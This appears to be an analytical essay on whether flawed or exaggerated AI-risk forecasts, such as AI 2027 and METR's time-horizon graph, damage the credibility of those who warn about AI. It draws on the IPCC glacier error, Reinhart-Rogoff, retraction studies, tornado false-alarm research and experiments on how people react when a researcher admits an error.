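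The team released a new model in December 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would be enough or how far the trend will accelerate. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Fourteen months earlier, titotal had made much the same complaint about acceleration.

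The clearest technical error was in the graph, and it exaggerated the warning. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), grading their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, say that the graph "contained an error". METR's 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown by the line on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their April 2025 model implied for the scenario. A reader who relied on the graph would have judged the forecast far too fast, even though growth on this measure almost exactly matched the model.

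### How the dated predictions have held up

Unusually for a warning, *AI 2027* contains many dated, checkable predictions. These are some of the results, from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading and from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
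| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| The largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to roughly 75%. They graded their own predictions, so a sceptic may want an independent assessment, but they did not choose the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February.

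The forecasters also moved their own dates, both later and earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming (the date by which he gave it a 50% chance) moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. One reason was that Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. That change removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, five times as much as METR's mistake could have added.

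In November the team became much more alarmed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR thought a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Using METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. All of them now expect that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked for corrections. Outsiders can check their arithmetic but not the METR estimate it relies on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR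 found most informative.

Naam reads the same period differently. He calculates that the task lengths in the original scenario are more than 100 times what OpenAI's and Google's internal records support at 80% reliability. Revenue and benchmark scores can exceed a forecast while AI still fails at much ordinary research work, so both assessments may be right about what they measure. The scenario's decisive events are set in 2027, so nobody can grade those yet.

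### Have the warnings been false alarms?

The year in the title of AI 2027 creates a risk for its writers. Todd notes that the scenario followed the course of events they considered most likely, not their median forecast. Someone might think an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, more than in any other year, and still think it 80% likely to happen in some other year. A politician who remembers only the title will treat the end of 2027 as a deadline.

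Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, has worried that people who predict AGI within a few years will lose credibility if it does not arrive by then. She does not think the case for preparing depends on an early date. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with AI safety advocates from late 2025, quotes her as saying that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem.

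The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". His main complaint, however, is that by overselling AI, the people who feared it helped enrich the companies building it and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. If so, exaggeration won them influence with policymakers, though not the policies they wanted. Marcus infers this from events and offers no evidence of what any official read or believed.

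In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting scientists except in menial work. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. By the standard Marcus applies to the people he criticises, those dismissals should reduce his credibility too. It is too early to judge his claim that AGI would not arrive within two or three years.

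People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf rarely name a failed prediction. After the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions, a writer who shares the advocates' fears asked Twitter users for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody supplied one that met the writer's standard. Some replies pointed to lesser failings. One policy group had proposed strict controls on models above a level of computing power that existing models had already passed, including a halt to the development of any not proved trustworthy. Another reply alleged that a protest group had said any model above that level risked causing extinction and later deleted the claim, but the writer could not confirm this.

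Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them followed the writer because they agreed about AI. The writer also set a high standard that excluded proposals for rules and vague statements that danger was near, which a casual listener is likely to remember as false alarms. When a commenter mentioned a popular account that regularly exaggerated safety research, the writer called such accounts sensational but did not count them as crying wolf. The search gives some reason to think that precise failed predictions of catastrophe were rare up to that point, but it cannot show whether people felt they had heard false alarms.

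### Why a good record may not persuade anyone

A track record depends largely on which forecasts it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled, one came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. None of the five was a prediction of catastrophe, and one success in five is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

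Todd, by contrast, looked at forecasts of AI progress over 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a Millennium Prize-type mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd's finding favors his own argument that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own wrong forecasts, most of which were too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes a similar experience. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

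Such records help policymakers judge the same people's next forecast of AI's abilities, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of harm. Someone can be right that AI will soon do a programmer's job and wrong that it will then escape control, and being right about the first may lead policymakers to trust the second more than they should.

They are even weaker evidence about policymakers, who would have to know the record before it could affect them. When the White House advisers Sacks and Krishnan declared the pessimists wrong in August 2025, they were reacting to one disappointing model, not to the faulty graph or titotal's critique. Kokotajlo called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse, but the two men had reasons to oppose regulation whatever the forecasts showed. Vance's case is more relevant because he had read the scenario. In the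 same interview, he was unsure whether the United States could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. He could have given that answer whether or not he trusted the forecast.

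## What followed earlier scientific errors

The AI cases are recent, and hardly anyone measured opinion before and after them. Researchers have measured the effects of older errors and false alarms in climate science, economics, medical research and weather forecasting, but most studied the public or other scientists rather than policymakers.

### A glacier forecast and some stolen emails

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, wrote that the chance of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". No peer-reviewed study supported that date.

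The Independent traced the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 to an April 1999 story in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The story quoted Syed Iqbal Hasnain, an Indian scientist, as giving that date, and Vladimir Kotlyakov, a Russian glaciologist, as apparently agreeing. Kotlyakov's own forecast was for 2350, so someone had probably scrambled the digits. *New Scientist* printed Hasnain's date the same year, the campaign group WWF repeated it from *New Scientist* in 2005, and the IPCC cited WWF.

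Readers could have caught the error without opening any of these sources. The IPCC's next sentence predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, which is a loss of 80% rather than a disappearance. Both areas also exceed the Himalayas' total glacier cover of about 33,000 square kilometres. Yet RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, found that the reviewers barely commented on the claim and that the WWF reference was missing from the first two drafts. The IPCC let its writers cite unreviewed reports if they scrutinised them carefully, but MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that nobody did so here.

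Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, looked up the sources in November 2009, and the *Sunday Times* ran the story in mid-January 2010. Hood (2010) reported that the IPCC promised on 18 January to investigate, while an expert said he had warned of the mistake. The IPCC admitted the error within days.

Climate science was already in trouble over "Climategate". In November 2009 someone had published more than a thousand emails taken from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating results and suppressing rival research, which are allegations of dishonesty rather than technical error. Inquiries later cleared Phil Jones and Michael Mann, the two scientists at the centre of the affair.

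Survey dates help separate the effects of the Climategate emails and the glacier story, which people often blame together for a loss of trust in climate science. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, surveyed 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010, after the emails came out but about two weeks before the glacier story. They also report results from May 2011.

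| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Are worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust scientists as a source on it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

The glacier error cannot have caused the fall in trust between the first two surveys, because the public had not yet heard of it. Trust did not fall further between the second and third. A brief dip in early 2010 could have gone undetected, and the inquiries that cleared Jones and Mann might have hidden a small loss, but there is no sign that the error did lasting damage to public trust in the United States.

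The climate scientists' emails probably reduced public trust somewhat. About a quarter of Americans had followed the story, and 53% of those, or about 13% of the population, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Among people who followed it, 80% of conservatives reported losing trust, compared with 9% of liberals. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that the scandal mainly affected people already inclined to doubt global warming. They also mention other causes of the decline in belief in global warming, including a rise in unemployment from 6.6% to 10% and a drop in news coverage. Other polls had found belief falling in the spring of 2009, months before the emails became public.

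Concern can also recover among people who distrust the experts. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) discusses a December 2012 poll in which 78% of Americans said temperatures were rising. This belief increased most among people with little trust in what scientists say about the environment.

Some political setbacks for climate policy also came too early for the glacier story to have caused them. A climate bill had stalled in the US Senate and the Copenhagen summit had failed to produce a binding treaty before the story appeared. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, but he did so because of the emails, and he had been calling global warming a hoax for years.

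The clearest official response to the error was a review requested by the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, which was to cover quality control and the use of unreviewed sources (IPCC, 2010). The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, finished the review in August 2010. It judged the assessment process a success overall but in need of reform, according to Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010). PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) lists recommendations for new management, more openness, more room for alternative views and better communication. In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, an executive committee and a fixed procedure for handling reported errors.

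Governments kept relying on the IPCC, and when they agreed the Paris climate treaty in 2015, they asked it for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. But the IPCC belongs to its member governments, which approve its summaries line by line, so those governments had more reason to repair it than to abandon it. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent in AI, but a think tank or blogger who warns about AI has no such tie to governments.

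The evidence for glacier loss was also much stronger than the evidence for most AI warnings. Scientists can measure glaciers, but nobody can check the forecast of an AI catastrophe against decades of smaller ones. The Conversation's *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100* reports later projections that two-thirds of the region's glaciers will vanish by the end of the century if emissions continue as usual. The false date for the glaciers' disappearance had also not reached the IPCC's summary for policymakers.

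### A spreadsheet and the case for austerity

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a short paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt", which became a favourite of politicians who wanted austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises to reduce public debt. It reported that growth collapsed in countries whose debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output. Three economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst could not reproduce the result from the published data, so they asked for the working spreadsheet and got it in April 2013. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, give these average yearly growth rates for 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009:

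| Public debt as a share of GDP | Growth as published | Growth as recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Over 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The famous mistake was a formula that stopped five rows too early, omitting Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Alone, it would have lowered average growth in the high-debt group only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Most of the gap between the corrected and published figures arose because Reinhart and Rogoff both left out some early post-war years for three countries and weighted every country equally, however long it had been deep in debt. New Zealand's only year in the calculation was 1951, a terrible one, and it counted as much as Britain's 19 years. The other six countries in the published calculation averaged about 1.2%.

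Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits the spreadsheet error and calls it minor. He defends equal weighting as normal practice that stops one country's peculiarities from dominating, and says he and Reinhart left out the post-war years because the data were doubtful. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 consecutive years in one country might not deserve 19 times the weight of one year. The weighting is therefore a disputed judgement, and it mattered more than the spreadsheet error. But a lay reader can understand a formula that misses five rows more easily than the argument about weights, which requires some statistics.

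Rogoff also complains that his critics ignored a longer 2012 paper, in which he and his co-authors had put average growth above the 90% debt threshold at 2.3%, almost exactly the critics' figure. This is a fair complaint about scholarship, but policymakers may keep citing an old result after a better one is published. In 2013 the budget plan of Paul Ryan, a leading Republican in the US House of Representatives, still cited the 2010 paper as its only source on how high debt affects growth.

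Opinions differ on whether the exposure changed policy. RealClearPolicy's *How the Case for Austerity Crumbled* (2013) suggests it may have "changed the course of policy". Business Insider's *The Strongest Evidence Yet* (2013) reports that within a week of the critique, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thought the effects had spread beyond the internet. The Christian Science Monitor's *EU austerity hawks shrug off criticism of flawed academic paper* (2013) found little effect a month later. The European Union was already relaxing its deficit targets because the economies under austerity were getting worse. Olli Rehn, the EU's economics commissioner, had often cited the paper but now wrote that his policy did not rest "on any single piece of research".

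Rehn's answer is convenient, but it may also be true. The Centre for European Reform's *European austerity* argues that governments had "latched onto" the research for intellectual support. A government that chose austerity for other reasons would not reverse it just because a paper it cited contained an error. The error probably had little effect on policy, but this is hard to establish because the recession gave governments a good reason to change course at the same time.

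Trust in economics in general also suffered somewhat. A German official told The Christian Science Monitor anonymously that governments had become "a lot more reluctant to take studies at face value". The newspaper also blames years of over-optimistic forecasts, such as the International Monetary Fund's 2010 prediction that five troubled eurozone economies would be growing by 1.5% a year by 2012. They shrank by 2.7%. But Reinhart kept her standing with official institutions and became the World Bank's chief economist in 2020.

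This is the older case that most resembles the use of METR's chart and *AI 2027*. A paper supplied a number simple enough for a politician to repeat, and people who wanted a certain policy repeated it without its qualifications. Here, though, economists elsewhere could test the claim against decades of growth figures. Researchers at the IMF and the European Central Bank had already tested it with other data and methods, and Rogoff says they reached broadly similar results.

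### What retractions cost other scientists

Retractions, in which a journal or the researchers formally withdraw a published paper, are common enough to show how often doubt spreads, which single scandals can't. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examines more than 1,100 of them in biomedicine. It compares citations to other papers on the same topics with citations to papers from the same journals and years.

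The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Related papers that were not themselves retracted lost 5.7%, with no sign of recovery in later years. Related papers lost no citations when the retraction was for plagiarism or a publisher's error, which cast no doubt on the findings.

Azoulay and colleagues examined 589 retractions, all of which left the results unusable, and found that neighbouring papers lost 7.8% of their citations when the researchers had deliberately deceived, but none on average when there was no sign of deception. Part of this reaction may be rational, since one discovered fraud can be a sign of others nearby. But academics cut their citations to the neighbouring papers, while scientists in companies hardly did. This suggests that some academics were protecting their own reputations by avoiding a subject associated with fraud.

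Funding from the US National Institutes of Health also fell in the affected fields, by more than the number of new papers did. The South Korean government cut investment in stem cell research for five years after Woo-Suk Hwang was exposed for falsely claiming to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Harvard researchers later showed that some of his lesser claims contained useful insights. South Korea's cut, which followed a fraud rather than an honest error, is as clear an example of spillover among policymakers as any in this literature.

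The distinction between error and dishonesty matters in the AI debate because opponents often describe errors as lies. If policymakers react as scientists do, an accusation of dishonesty could damage the credibility of a concern more than the error itself.

A retraction also reduces citations to the scientists' earlier work, but apparently only if somebody else reports the problem. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 667 retracted papers from all fields and about 45,000 earlier papers by the same people. The earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year, growing to 12.5% after five years, when the researchers had not reported the error themselves, and lost none when they had. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations either way.

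Lu and colleagues caution that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, so this does not prove that admitting an error helps. People who report their own mistakes may also be more careful in general, and their colleagues may know it. Only about a fifth of retractions were self-reported, so the people who come forward are unusual.

Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study of retracted papers with several co-authors. The most eminent tenth of co-authors saw almost no effect on their other work, while the rest lost citations. A junior researcher who shares a byline with a well-known AI scientist may therefore be harmed by a mistake that barely affects the senior one. After proven misconduct, however, eminent scientists lose more than obscure ones, MIT News reports.

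None of these percentages should be applied to policymakers. Citations reflect what scientists choose to build on, and journals formally warn them with retraction notices. Most reports and open letters on AI appear outside journals, so their errors bring no comparable notice. Even in science, criticism without a notice has much less effect. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cuts citations by more than half, whereas a failed replication seems to have little or no effect.

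### False alarms about tornadoes

Most research on the cry-wolf effect is about weather. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms by this definition.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published some of the strongest evidence of harm from false alarms in 2009. They compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across places where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms, controlling for tornado strength and other differences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Residents may have stopped taking shelter, but casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings.

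Surveys that asked people directly have produced conflicting answers. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but did not perceive false alarms as more frequent. If they had not noticed the extra false alarms, those alarms probably did not make them complacent, and some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

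Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter. However, the average county had a false-alarm rate of almost 90%, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. With so little variation, a real effect would be easy to miss. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may somewhat reduce the response to warnings, but they do not support the idea that people generally stop listening.

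Avoiding false alarms also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning. The change reduces false alarms, which Simmons told the newspaper has merit, but it also means that forecasters miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Someone who warns about AI only when certain would face the same trade-off.

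Warnings about AI catastrophe are harder to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires quickly, and people in the region hear many of them, so they can learn how reliable they are. If a resident thinks it equally likely that tornadoes follow 25% of warnings or only 5%, 20 warnings without a tornado reduce the chance that the 25% figure is right to under 1%. Now suppose an official gives even chances to two views of AI, one that it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other that it has none. Ten years without a catastrophe can feel like a long run of false alarms, but they lower the chance that the first view is right only from 50% to about 47%.

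Sheltering doesn't stop a tornado, so residents can find out afterwards whether the warning was right. But a safety law might prevent the disaster it was meant for, which would make a correct warning look false. Dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do are more like tornado warnings, because anyone can check them when the date arrives.

### What seems to limit the damage

Of the protections against spillover, independent evidence has the best support. Azoulay and colleagues compared neighbouring papers that had relied on the retracted work with those that had not. Papers that had cited the retracted one lost 14.8% of their citations. Older papers on the same topic that the retracted one had cited gained 6.1%, probably because scientists who stayed in the field returned to sounder work. Researchers who warn about AI can apply this by showing which of their claims would still hold without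 any one source. Few claims in the early papers on biological weapons would have met that standard, because those papers relied repeatedly on one classroom exercise.

The evidence that self-correction helps is promising but weaker. METR found and announced its own mistake, while outsiders exposed the errors of Siegel, Hancock, and Reinhart and Rogoff, and METR faced the least difficulty afterward. This fits the pattern in Lu and colleagues' data, but in both cases the self-reported mistakes may simply have been more forgivable.

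Institutional reform is the hardest to judge, because the IPCC is a single case and trust in scientists had stopped falling by the time anyone could have noticed the new rules. Reform may matter more to officials than to the public, since it gives officials a defensible reason to keep using a source that has embarrassed them. Retraction notices are often unclear about what went wrong, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest a standard set of labels that would distinguish an honest mistake from fraud. This more modest change would suit AI research too.

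## Experiments on error, correction and evidence

Researchers can test whether admitting a mistake protects a scientist's reputation with an experiment that randomly assigns who reads the admission, but they cannot learn this from retraction records. Psychologists have run several such experiments on the public and on scientists. There are fewer experiments on legislators, and these test how politicians respond to information rather than to an exposed mistake.

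### What an admission does for the speaker

In the experiment closest to the AI cases, *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme tested how readers judged a science blogger who had overstated a study's findings, with and without an admission of the error. According to *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), the admission lowered readers' opinion of the blogger's expertise but raised their opinion of the blogger's integrity and goodwill. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on what a policymaker wants from the speaker. Expertise may matter most to an aide who needs someone to explain how AI models work, while honesty may matter more to an aide choosing which of two lobbyists to believe.

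A much larger survey found no such loss of perceived competence. In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate "Researcher X", who had published an interesting result, and then to rate X again after each of eight possible sequels. Four of the sequels are listed below, with the changes in ratings given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a moderate one.

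| What happened next | X's ability | X's ethics | Belief in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Publishing the failure raised X's perceived ability as much as confirmation by an unrelated researcher would have, even though respondents now doubted the result. When another researcher failed to repeat the study, X lost standing by criticising the new work, but gained by agreeing that the original result might be wrong or by investigating the difference. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, although they were more forgiving of a colleague who simply moved on.

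These results are probably too optimistic. The same people rated all the sequels, so they could easily see what the survey was comparing, and hardly anyone will say that hiding a failure makes a scientist more ethical. They also knew nothing about X's subject, politics or funding. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that such details could change the outcome, for instance if the critics had a conflict of interest. A failed replication is also easier to forgive than a citation to an article that does not exist, because careful researchers sometimes get a result by luck that nobody can repeat, but they would catch a fake citation by checking their references.

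Scientists seem to expect a failed replication to damage their own reputation more than they would let it damage a colleague's. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that a large study had failed to repeat a finding, which was their own for some participants and a colleague's for others. In the scenario, the scientist responsible then either wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or insisted that the effect was real. On a five-point scale of reputational damage, participants who imagined their own finding expected an average of 2.87, while those judging a colleague gave an average of 2.24. They rated the damage to the colleague's scientific reputation in particular at 2.03 after an admission and 2.33 after a refusal.

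Fetterman and Sassenberg also measured a form of spillover by asking whether participants would be suspicious of the colleague's other work. Suspicion averaged 2.05 after an admission and 2.27 after a refusal, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their paper mistakenly reports that admission explained 20% of the variation in overall reputational damage across the whole sample, when the other statistics in the same row imply 2%.

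Altenmüller and colleagues' first experiment compared an admission with a refusal, so it could not show which of the two changed people's minds. Their second experiment added a group that got neither. All 288 participants read an interview with a fictional psychologist about one of his old studies. Depending on the version, he called the findings definite, called them preliminary and said he had some doubts, or did not comment on their reliability. Participants then rated him on six-point scales.

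| Average rating | No doubts | No comment | Some doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Expressing doubt made no significant difference compared with saying nothing, while insisting that the findings were definite lowered every rating. The paper's full title says that self-criticism *increases* trustworthiness and credibility, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports. The psychologist also only treated his results as provisional, which is easier to admire than admitting a specific mistake.

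Promising to work differently had a clearer benefit. In a separate interview, a researcher who said he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data scored 4.31 for credibility, compared with 3.76 for one who was undecided and 3.46 for one who refused. Someone who has made an error about AI might therefore gain more credibility by explaining how they will check future figures than by apologising, although nobody has tested that comparison.

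In their first experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 of the 521 people who finished because they failed questions about what the researcher had said. That is reasonable for measuring how people react to a statement they have understood, but the findings may apply less well to a busy legislature. A fifth of a fairly well-educated sample got the interview's main points wrong just after reading it, and a politician who skims a correction may do no better.

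### Whether the field benefits too

Admitting an error may increase trust in a speaker without increasing trust in the speaker's field. Five later experiments, with 2,420 Americans in all, used made-up news articles about a professor whose finding had failed to replicate. The professor admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or made no comment. In the three experiments that measured trust, readers trusted the professor more after an admission. Their trust in science, psychology or medicine was not significantly higher than when the professor stood by the finding or made no comment.

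The last of the five experiments changed the "no comment" version to say that nobody had contacted the professor. Compared with that version, an admission raised support for funding the professor's own research but slightly lowered support for funding science in general. The second effect may be a fluke, but it is still a reason to doubt that one researcher's candour improves the standing of others. The experiments cannot show how much the failed finding itself hurt the field, because every version of the article reported the failure.

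News of many failed replications does lower trust in a field. In *No replication, no trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) told participants how many of 100 psychology studies other researchers had replicated. Trust in psychologists averaged 4.63 out of 7 among those told 39 and 5.26 among those told 83. This difference is moderate, at 0.49 standard deviations, and a second experiment found almost the same one, 0.48.

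An earlier group's average guess for the number was 61, so 83 was good news and 39 was bad news. Participants who read that the number was 61 rated their trust at 4.94, about halfway between the other two groups. The loss from bad news was therefore only about half the difference between those two groups, and it was not statistically significant.

Wingen and colleagues then tried to restore trust, but could not show that anything worked. Trust rose from 4.66 to 4.80 when participants also read that psychology had become more transparent, and from 4.35 to 4.54 when they read that a new project had repeated 83 of 100 recent studies. Chance could explain both increases. Average trust was lower when the failures were blamed on bad research practices than when no explanation was given (4.45 against 4.76), but this difference was not significant either. Most groups had fewer than 100 people, so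 the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Their explanations were also only a few sentences long. *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* reports an experiment with 390 participants that used a detailed video. People who learned about the reforms as well as the crisis had more trust in researchers and in current findings, but less trust in past findings. This is reasonable, since the reforms came too late to improve the old studies. An advocate briefing a legislator may have time for an explanation that long, but a correction on social media has no room for one.

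Much AI research appears as preprints, which are papers that researchers put online before other experts have checked them for errors. Wingen reports in *Trust in Science* that people without scientific training found papers labeled as preprints just as credible as reviewed articles. They found preprints less credible when they also read a short explanation of the difference.

Almost none of this research involves AI experts. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, described in Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*, found that the public sees AI scientists differently from scientists as a whole. The psychology professor in these experiments also wasn't promoting a company or proposing a law. People may be less generous when the person admitting the mistake works for a company that would profit from the claim.

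### False alarms and stated probabilities

The experimental evidence on false alarms comes from *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often its warnings were false alarms. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part, and the researchers described the cry-wolf effect they found as moderate.

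Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. A program that almost never gives a false alarm has to omit warnings on many risky nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

False alarms are sometimes a sign of good advice. In other versions of this task, salting cost $1,000 and the penalty for an icy road was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. On a night with a 20% chance, not salting would cost $1,200 on average, compared with $1,000 for salting. The program should therefore recommend salt on every such night, even though about four out of five of those warnings will be false alarms.

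People coped better with less accurate forecasts when they knew the odds. In one road-salting experiment, the researchers made the forecasts less accurate partway through. On nights when salting was worth the money, participants who saw only a predicted temperature then salted less often, falling from 63% of the time to 58%. Those who also saw the chance of freezing salted more often, rising from 64% to 72%. The first group seems to have lost faith in the forecasts, while the second noticed that the risk had gone up.

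This supports the advice to attach a probability to a warning about AI, but the participants had dozens of nights to learn what a 20% chance means, and politicians get no such practice with AI catastrophes. The stakes were also play money, and no participant had a political reason to call the forecaster an alarmist.

Kreps and Kriner did include politics in their experiments on COVID-19, which tested how more than 6,000 Americans reacted to scientific uncertainty. Emphasising uncertainty could erode trust in some contexts. Playing it down could win support for a while, but a later reversal in the projections might weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. A campaigner who needs a vote next week may therefore have less reason to be frank about uncertainty than a researcher who hopes to advise legislators for ten years.

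In the same experiments, criticism from leading Democrats damaged trust in the science more than criticism from Republicans did, presumably because people expected Democrats to defend it. If the same is true of AI risk debates, a rebuke from someone who shares a speaker's concerns, such as Melanie Mitchell's correction of Senator Murphy, could damage the credibility of those concerns more than the same rebuke from an investor who opposes regulation.

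### Experiments on legislators

In a 2021 field experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and randomly varied the content of the emails. Stories about AI raised engagement by about 30% compared with basic information, and expert information did no better than the stories.

Engagement here means clicking on links and registering for an event. If 10 in 100 offices would have responded to the basic email, a 30% increase makes that 13. Someone who clicks on a story may still reject it, and may be an aide whose employer never hears about it. The experiment therefore measures what gets an office's attention, not what the office believes. It suggests that accuracy and technical detail give a speaker no special advantage in getting attention, so a vivid story containing a mistake might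 spread as easily as a sound report. This is only an inference, because Schiff and Schiff did not test false information. They also sent the emails before ChatGPT existed, when few offices had heard much about AI.

Information can affect what legislators do as well as what they click on. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a US state legislature that randomly selected which members were briefed on particular bills. Briefed members were more likely to cosponsor those bills. This is evidence that facts can influence legislators despite interests and party, at least on bills where members have not yet taken a side. A mistake in a briefing could therefore matter, since a legislator who acts on good information can presumably act on bad information.

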